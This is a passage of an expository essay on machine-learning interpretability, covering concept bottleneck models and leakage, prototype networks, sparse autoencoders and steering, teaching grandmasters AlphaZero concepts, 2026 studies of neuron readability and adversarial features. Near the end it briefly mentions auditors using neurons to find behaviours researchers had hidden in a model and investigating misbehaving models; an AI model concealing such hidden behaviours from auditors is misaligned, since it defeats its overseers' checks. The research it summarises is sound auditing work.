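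One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint, are findings that radiologists themselves use to assign the grade. Training needs X-rays that carry both a grade y and radiologists' concept values c. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from the X-rays and fits f to predict the grade from the radiologists' concept values. Only at test time does f receive g's predictions.
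- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so that f can adjust to the mistakes g tends to make.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where the sum runs over the concepts. The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

Suppose, to simplify, that f computes the grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, with both concepts scored from 0 to 3. For one X-ray, g outputs 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the predicted grade is 2.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 1.2. The correction also explains the original prediction by showing that half of it came from the spur score.

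Changing a concept's value shows how the model's prediction depends on that concept, but not whether the concept causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis without causing it. Changing the swelling value would still change the prediction.

### The original results

The second task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from a collection called CUB, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

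| Training | Bird accuracy | Knee grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The knee error is the root mean square error, in grades. All three concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match it. All three were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, an average of nearly four out of 112 per photograph.

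Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models responded best when every concept was replaced, because their f had learned from true values. Jointly trained models responded worse, and with a very small λ on the knee data, corrections slightly increased the error. A concept model that predicts well therefore may not improve when someone corrects its concepts.

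Corrections also improved accuracy on birds, but that result is harder to interpret. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. The corrections therefore described the species rather than the individual bird. They call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and because real experts make mistakes. Neither simulation involved radiologists or birdwatchers.

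Another of their tests showed a problem similar to the ruler one. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training it appears against many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly. The bottleneck reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, since g can still use the background to predict a concept.

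### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later concept models are either soft or hard. Soft models pass f a graded score for each concept, such as 0.9 for "black wings", or a richer set of numbers, while hard models pass only yes or no. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of each kind with an ordinary ResNet-50 network on CUB and on two collections of photographs with labelled object parts.

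| Dataset | Ordinary network | Best soft model | Best hard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 75% | 10% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 83% | 70% |

The accuracy gap has closed on birds. The gap on the other datasets depends on whether the model may use graded scores. The soft models that scored 74% and 83% predicted their concepts poorly, with concept accuracies of 72% and 77%. The best scores among soft models with at least 95% concept accuracy were 73% and 81%.

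All these models need people to label concepts in thousands of images, and much recent work tries to avoid that. One method asks a language model to list attributes for each class and uses an image-and-text model to score every picture against every phrase. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, obtained 143 phrases for CIFAR-10 and 4,751 for ImageNet from GPT-3 in this way. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) objects that a language model writes its list without seeing the images, so it may include distinctions that the image network cannot make. In that paper's method, a sparse autoencoder first finds directions in the network's activations, and then a language model that can read images names each direction from the pictures that activate it most.

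Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, also start from a sparse autoencoder, but they keep only the directions a task needs. They train an unconstrained "teacher" classifier, find the images where the concept model's predictions differ most from the teacher's, add a concept that reduces the difference, and repeat. On a ten-class set of everyday photographs, the eleventh round added a toothed-chain concept that helped with chainsaws. Across six image datasets, the concept models averaged 145 concepts and scored 0.4 points below their teachers. They scored higher than the teacher on a 102-class flower dataset and within two points of it on skin lesions. The teachers were themselves small networks on top of a fixed image model, so the comparison does not show what a fully retrained network would achieve.

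The gap widens when the explanation must be short enough for a person to read. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) limits each competing method to about 30 concepts per decision, and the unconstrained network is more accurate than all of them on every dataset. *FaCT* (2025) reports that accuracy on ImageNet rises with the number of concepts active in each image. Stammer and colleagues' skin-lesion model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can hold about seven things in mind at once. Individual predictions can require far fewer concepts, though. One model needed only two to identify a gorilla with over 90% confidence and 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence.

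Better networks may lose less accuracy when they have to use concepts. Shen and colleagues measured how much of their accuracy 14 pretrained image networks kept when predictions were limited to a small number of concepts. The more accurate networks generally kept a larger share. They call this share interpretability, but it would also rise if a concept score contained hidden information about the label.

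### When a concept unit carries more than its concept

Critics call this problem leakage. Take four equally common bird species, two with brown wings and two with black. In an invented model, the "black wings" unit gives these average scores:

| Species | True wing colour | Unit's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Brown | 0.02 |
| B | Brown | 0.10 |
| C | Black | 0.90 |
| D | Black | 0.98 |

The unit's scores always give the correct wing colour when rounded. But if the scores vary little within each species, f can distinguish all four species from this unit alone. A reader who sees "black wings: yes" next to the answer "species D" gets a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because the choice between C and D depended on a difference of 0.08 that has nothing to do with wing colour.

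Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the loss, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but never penalises it for carrying other information. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. Leakage between concepts can arise in the same way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a toy label that is positive when either of two concepts is present. If the first is absent, the label depends on the second, so training improves label prediction by making the first unit's score carry some information about the second concept.

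*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) introduced a test with handwritten digits, which *GlanceNets* (2022) describes in detail. Researchers train a model with two units, one for "this is a 4" and one for "this is a 5". They then feed it only the other eight digits and train a second classifier to tell odd from even using the two units. Since none of these digits is a 4 or a 5, the units should not help, and accuracy above 50% indicates leakage.

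To measure leakage in a working model, Alshami and colleagues use a score based on mutual information, I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For concept i it is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the unit's output, cᵢ is the true concept and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. True wing colour narrows four species to two and so supplies 1 bit. The leaky unit supplies both bits, and its score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. After rounding, the unit supplies 1 bit and its score drops to zero.

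The score needs careful interpretation because researchers can only estimate mutual information for real networks. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their estimates depended on which classifier they used to make them. A low score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scores 0.052 and one with richer concept representations scores 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, belongs to a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

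A more direct check is to measure how accurate a model can be using only its concepts. PartImageNet has 40 part concepts for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true yes-or-no concept labels, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models reached 71 to 75% on the same dataset, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain. Almudévar and colleagues found a similar case in MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects in controlled positions. Their ordinary concept model identified the object's shape 99.9% of the time, but only about 24% of the time when it had to round its concept values.

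### What stopping leakage costs

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes nearly all the leakage that Alshami and colleagues could measure. It also explains why the best hard model has 10% accuracy on PartImageNet, which is close to what the concepts alone allow. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that even hard concepts may leak. For instance, a jointly trained network could wrongly answer "yes" on a few photographs because that combination of answers helps identify the species.

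Almudévar and colleagues keep graded scores but add a penalty. For a yes-or-no concept it amounts to

γ·(z − t)²

where z is the unit's activation and t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the activation for every black-winged bird towards the same number, which leaves less room to encode the species. A larger γ pulls harder.

With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB, from 91.1% to 88.7% on a set of animal photographs, and from 73.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10. A further test withheld some known attributes from the concept list and measured how much the units still revealed about them. The method was much more convincing on artificial images than on photographs. On MPI3D, which uses artificial images, the penalty removed all of this information. On CIFAR-10, the units resolved 18.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes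 without the penalty and 17.6% with the strongest penalty.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Instead, the leaked information should stay separate from the named concepts, so that correcting a concept still has the right effect. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign.

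Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a term to the training loss that measures the label error when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. The model then has to use the true concepts properly when it receives them, and it can use the other information only to fill the gaps. In one experiment, the model had only 22 of the CUB concepts and 500 extra units with no assigned meaning. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage, and predicted the named concepts about as well. Its accuracy also improved when someone corrected its concepts.

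For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the leak-free one does.

The leaky model is right on at least a quarter of the test photographs where the leak-free model is wrong, and the unnamed units are the most likely source of that advantage. If so, a list of named concepts would omit what made the difference on those photographs. Five large weights can match even when 500 small ones decide the close cases. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more and gets more answers wrong.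 That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model as a tool, but its concept list is still not a complete account of its predictions.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage of information about the label when the concepts are incomplete. It treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable, because a unit called "red" that also tracks "edible" no longer means what its name suggests.

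### Whether the units detect what they name

A unit can be free of leakage and still have the wrong name. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on synthetic pictures in which one attribute had been replaced, for example by giving a familiar species a different wing colour. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance on this test, and detected the loss of the old one 50 to 61% of the time.

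The likely reason is the labelling scheme that Koh and colleagues introduced. It gives every bird of a species the same attribute list, so a unit can predict "black wings" correctly by identifying the species and using its list. The species then determines the concepts, which is the reverse of the order the model displays. Concept accuracy of 96% on ordinary photographs doesn't rule this out, because real birds almost always have the wings typical of their species.

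Heatmaps of the concept units support the same conclusion, though less reliably. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each unit's heatmap fell on the part that the unit was supposed to detect. On birds, the models averaged 26 to 40% with one heatmap method and 53 to 68% with another. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are small, they averaged below 10% with every method.

### What nobody thought to name

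Even if concept units were perfect, whoever wrote the list would still decide which concepts the model uses. This is a small problem for arthritis grading, because radiologists define the grade by the same findings that the model uses. Koh and colleagues recommend concept models for such tasks. But most labels have no such definition. People don't identify a friend's dog by working through a list of attributes, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need.

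Rudin expects less to be lost, because an interpretable model might also find and use any pattern important enough to improve a black box. That is plausible for a table of arrests, but less so for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated, because an annotator cannot list a feature that no one has noticed. A strict bottleneck built from annotators' concepts would exclude such features, and a leaky one could let them in under the name of a familiar concept.

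Koh and colleagues suggest recovering accuracy by adding a side channel that takes information straight from the image to the label. But the side channel may also contain the named concepts, so correcting one of them no longer has a clean effect on the label. Sparse autoencoders can instead find directions that nobody listed in advance, but these then have to be named. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that proposes a name and tests it on generated or edited images, and they say that checking its names remains an open problem. Their method also copies any shortcut the teacher model uses. If a direction matches no existing word, people would have to learn a new concept, and the classifier would no longer be reasoning only with concepts they already had.

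### Prototypes in place of names

Prototype networks explain their classifications with example image patches instead of named concepts. Rudin describes one design, "This looks like that", which adds a layer of prototypes to the end of a deep network. During training, the layer picks out patches of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat of another. Given a new photograph, the network finds the patches most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results to get a score for every species. The explanation shows each matching patch with its prototype. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

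The matches are part of the computation, so the explanation is faithful about which patches counted, but it does not show how the matched patches are alike. The network measures similarity in its own representation, which need not match how alike two pictures look, as Engstrom and colleagues found for ordinary networks. Rudin supports the design by comparing it with how experts point to parts of an image, but reports no experiment on whether people see the same similarities. One could test this by showing people a patch from a new photograph beside several prototypes, asking which it most resembles, and counting how often they choose the network's match.

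Even if people and the network match the same images, they may rely on different features. The network may match two striped heads because of the stripes or because of a fine grain in the feathers that only it can detect, and people would choose the same pair in both cases. To tell the difference, researchers would have to remove the stripes, keep the grain, and see whether the similarity score falls.

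## The view that classifiers should be free to use any feature that predicts

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks both limit how a classifier may reach its answer. Some researchers would instead let the classifier use any feature that predicts the label. Some of these researchers put accuracy first and accept a model that nobody understands. Others still want to understand the model, but they expect people to learn its features rather than train it to use features people already use.

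### Accuracy first

The best-known argument for putting accuracy first predates modern image classifiers. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. By Breiman's estimate, 98% of them assumed an equation for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, fitted it to data, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown, looked for any function that predicted well, and judged it by its accuracy on held-out data.

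Breiman argued, in part, that a readable model can mislead. Its coefficients describe nature only if its equation resembles nature, and comparing models' accuracy often can't establish which equation does. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually have errors within 1% of the best. These models differ on which variables matter. Rudin is encouraged by having so many models to choose from, but Breiman took it as a reason to distrust explanations based on a readable one.

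Readable models were also less accurate. A single decision tree is easy to follow. When Breiman showed one to a group of Colorado judges, one of them immediately picked out the district that was delaying trials. A random forest grows many trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their votes. It is usually more accurate, but nobody can make sense of a vote among 100 trees.

| Task | Inputs per case | Single tree's error | Forest's error |
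|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite data | 36 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest removed the most errors on the digits, where each input is a pixel, and barely helped with diabetes, where each input is a medical measurement. This fits the suspicion that Rudin's evidence from tables may not apply to photographs.

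Breiman recommended adding thousands of features that each carry a little information, whereas textbooks of the time advised statisticians to keep only a few informative ones. One digit-reading system that used thousands of small geometric features and more than 1,000 decision trees misread 0.7% of its test digits, close to the human error rate. The faint grain in a dog's fur would be another such feature. Excluding it because it is unfamiliar would discard information, and in medicine a less accurate classifier misses more tumours.

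The philosopher Alex John London defended black boxes in medicine on similar grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were justified because it worked. On this view, doctors can also use a diagnostic network without knowing how it works, if it proves accurate in careful trials.

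The usual reply is that a trial validates a model only for the conditions of the trial. Breiman acknowledges that the theory behind these methods assumes that the data come independently from the same distribution. In an invented example, half the moles photographed at a skin clinic are malignant, and staff put a ruler beside 80% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. A classifier that looks only for the ruler is right 85% of the time. Testing it on held-back photographs from the same clinic won't expose the problem, because the rulers follow the same pattern there. At a second clinic, where half the moles are also malignant but staff put a ruler in every picture, the classifier calls every mole malignant and is right half the time.

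The comparison with aspirin is weaker because aspirin acts on body chemistry that is much the same in every hospital, whereas a network's input includes everything in the photograph, even the effects of the photographer's habits. An accurate network can also fail under conditions that ordinary trials don't include, such as the attacks that Ilyas and colleagues used.

A defender can answer that the model should be validated at more clinics and with more cameras. This would expose its reliance on rulers as soon as the tests included a clinic that uses them differently. But someone has to guess which conditions to vary, which is much easier if they know that the model uses rulers. Breiman's advice in *Statistical Modeling* to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why" leaves room for such knowledge.

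### Finding and testing a model's own features

Researchers who want to understand a freely trained model usually start by looking for the units it computes with. Anthropic (2023) judged that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to serve as these units, and trained sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations instead. Nobody chooses these directions in advance, so they need not match any human concept, and researchers then have to describe each one and test the description.

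To describe a direction, software usually collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model says what they have in common. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, automated this labelling for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Goodfire found that training the autoencoder on chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat. A dictionary of features therefore depends on the data its makers chose as well as on the model.

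Examples show only what a direction goes along with. To find out what it does, researchers change it and watch the output. As *Towards Monosemanticity*, a summary of Anthropic's 2023 work, points out, they can record every neuron in a network at once and silence or stimulate any of them. The same is possible for a direction. If the autoencoder writes the activations as a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, researchers set the first feature to a new value v by replacing a with

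a + (v − f₁)d₁

and letting the later layers run as usual. Setting v to zero removes the feature, and a large v exaggerates it. If d₁ has the label "floppy ears", removing it should lower the scores of floppy-eared breeds and leave the score for "car" alone. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recalls a famous case in which Anthropic held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at an artificially high level. The resulting chatbot brought up the bridge constantly.

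Interventions can also mislead. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Adding together two directions that each steered towards one task could also steer the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way. Directions that arise in ordinary training may be more predictable, but testing one at a single strength still does not establish what it does at another.

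### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

If no familiar words fit a feature, people may have to learn it from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so it is not a classifier.

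For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations, using as few of the activations as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ holds the activations t steps into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those t steps into a rejected one. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To get difficult concepts, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

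The next two checks left fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates. First, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and tested whether it then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped any concept whose direction could be rebuilt as accurately from positions in human games as from positions in AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

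The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's leading grandmasters. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

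| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated it to the same square. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called it "clever". That player had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

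The numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The puzzles used before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with neural networks as students, and random positions helped much less than positions chosen for the concept. At least one grandmaster seems not to have learned a concept he studied, since he found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle beforehand but missed it in another afterwards.

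The study is good evidence that some superhuman concepts are learnable, at least by world-class players and after heavy filtering. It is weaker evidence about classifiers, because chess players can see every piece and the difficulty is working out what to do with them. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features may be too faint, or too thinly spread over the image, for people to see at all.

### New words for machine concepts

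Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should coin new words for such concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar-looking feature probably differs from the human concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept *sentiment* with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in unknown ways.

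They also think that words determine how detailed an explanation should be. People would almost never be able to reuse a term for one exact pattern of activation, and they would learn very little from a term as general as "thing". The words that survive in a language have a level of detail between these extremes, and people can combine them with words they already have.

To show how this might work, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the list of numbers representing each new word and left the model's existing weights unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another their variety. A third stood for answers the model rated highly, and using it helped show what those answers were like. The first two words taught the model human concepts, so only the third did what interpretability needs, which is to help people understand the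 model's concepts.

One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that longer descriptions would be hopelessly cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of using the word. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it does not support the title's stronger claim that understanding is impossible with existing vocabulary.

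They also accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that a useful new word has to refer to something people can understand. Their example of something people can't understand is adversarial examples, which they say people will be unable to reason about, so the gap between humans and machines will not close by itself. That example is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to teach people a classifier's features. Ilyas and colleagues assume much the same about the features behind adversarial examples. A name would let researchers refer to one of these features and measure it, but they might still be unable to say what it was.

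Ayonrinde places more emphasis on communication, arguing that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the particular person receiving it, and effectively communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. If so, an explanation that fails might succeed with the same person after some teaching. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that chess players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond.

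### What researchers found in single neurons in 2026

People would have less to learn if most of a model's features were already familiar, but in 2023 that looked unlikely. Cammarata of Goodfire recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

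Researchers reported very different results in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's features. In October, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons look incoherent because training gradually extends what they respond to. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

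Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. In *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026), Shone and Dunlap explain that researchers who say a neuron has one job may mean that it responds to a coherent set of inputs, that a short description fits it, or that it plays a single causal role. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs have little in common, but its contribution to the output is the same, so Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they contribute. They also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

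Goodfire's more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the descriptions themselves. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a description of each. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the passages it had to rule out were random text, which is easier to reject than text on a related subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

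Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that only the strong activations need much explaining. inneratom-ai points out that this test left a block of always-active neurons untouched, and that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons if we count that block. In the largest of the Gemma 3 models, keeping the loss within the same limit takes about 286,000 neurons for each word fragment. A person would need weeks to read that many descriptions, even if every one were accurate.

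Nobody trained these models to make their internal features match human concepts. If most of their neurons are readable anyway, Mądry was wrong, at least about language models, to see no hope for interpretability without intervening in training. The findings also weaken the case for a new vocabulary, since the descriptions use ordinary words. But Hewitt and colleagues' warning about familiar labels still applies. Cammarata describes a "Titanic neuron" whose seemingly unrelated activations often turn out to predict that the next word is "boat", which its name didn't make clear.

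It is unclear how far the findings extend to image classifiers. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which already divides the world into human concepts, whereas an image classifier starts from pixels. The closest evidence is Cammarata's own retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer became almost entirely readable with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable, though smaller networks had coarser features, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on the main directions in which the activations vary.

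Even if a classifier's neurons are readable, it could also use unreadable features. An adversarial perturbation might work by slightly shifting thousands of neurons, each with a sensible description of what activates it strongly. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. Researchers could settle this for an image classifier by attacking it and checking whether the descriptions of its neurons predict which ones change.

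### Whether these methods have delivered

Sceptics think the programme of explaining networks from their parts has a poor record. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but they found a different pattern in another collection of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but the neurons they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

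AI Frontiers also doubts that the goal is attainable. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The article quotes deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said of image classifiers in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contained a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

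This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole network, but weaker against an explanation of one decision, which may depend on only a few features. For example, a concept model needed two concepts to identify a gorilla. But nobody can tell in advance which decisions will be simple, and the classification of a pedestrian in an unusual costume at dusk may need a much longer explanation than that of a pedestrian in daylight.

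AI Frontiers published the article before the 2026 work on neurons, which has not persuaded everyone. *Media Monitor* cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

The first practical tests gave mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities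 update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into parts and fully explaining how they work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey gives the growing need to investigate misbehaving models as a reason, so the change is not an admission that the methods failed.

Potts defends interpretability's record on improving models. In 2013, for instance, two researchers developed a new way to trace a network's predictions back to its inputs and used it to find a better ImageNet classifier than any before it. Potts concedes that interpretability has no comparable success in safety. Potts thinks someone responsible for judging a model's risks today should rely mainly on extensive adversarial testing of its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

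## Whether features people cannot see are properties of the data or flaws of the model

The dispute over how to handle predictive features that people cannot see matters much less if no such features exist. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several researchers' comments on the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, along with replies in which Engstrom and colleagues describe two "worlds". In one, attacks exploit bugs. The network responds to some pattern that does not help it classify new photographs, perhaps because it overfitted its training set. In the other, attacks flip patterns that do help the network classify new photographs.

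If a faint grain really is coarser in dogs' fur than in cats', it is a property of the data, and a faithful explanation may have to include it. But when the network is only responding too strongly to a speckle unrelated to dogs, engineers should repair the network, and people don't need to learn to interpret the speckle.

### Attacks that fool only one network

The usual attack changes a picture in whatever direction makes a network more confident of the wrong label, and some of those changes may be real clues. Nakkiran gives the example of pushing a dog towards "plane", which may turn the picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks of the same design from different random starting points, then searched for perturbations that minimise

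L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The first term falls as f comes to prefer the wrong label. The second stays low only while the other ten networks still give the right one. A bluer dog would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the search avoids it and settles on changes that affect f alone.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
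|---|---|---|
| Success against the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on correct labels after training on the perturbed pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

These attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The last two rows repeat the fixed-target experiment, in which every cat receives a perturbation towards "deer" and the label "deer". Nakkiran's perturbations contained nothing that a new network could use to recognise real deer, so the visible cat was the only thing that predicted the label. The network therefore learned to call cats deer and scored far below the 10% that guessing would give.

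Even the standard attack worked less well in Nakkiran's repetition than in the original experiment. The original network learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects, but Nakkiran's learned more from the visible objects, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the total distance instead of the change to each value, the network learned slightly more from the perturbations, by 33.2% to 27.3%. How much a network learns from invisible patterns relative to visible ones therefore seems to depend on how researchers make the attack.

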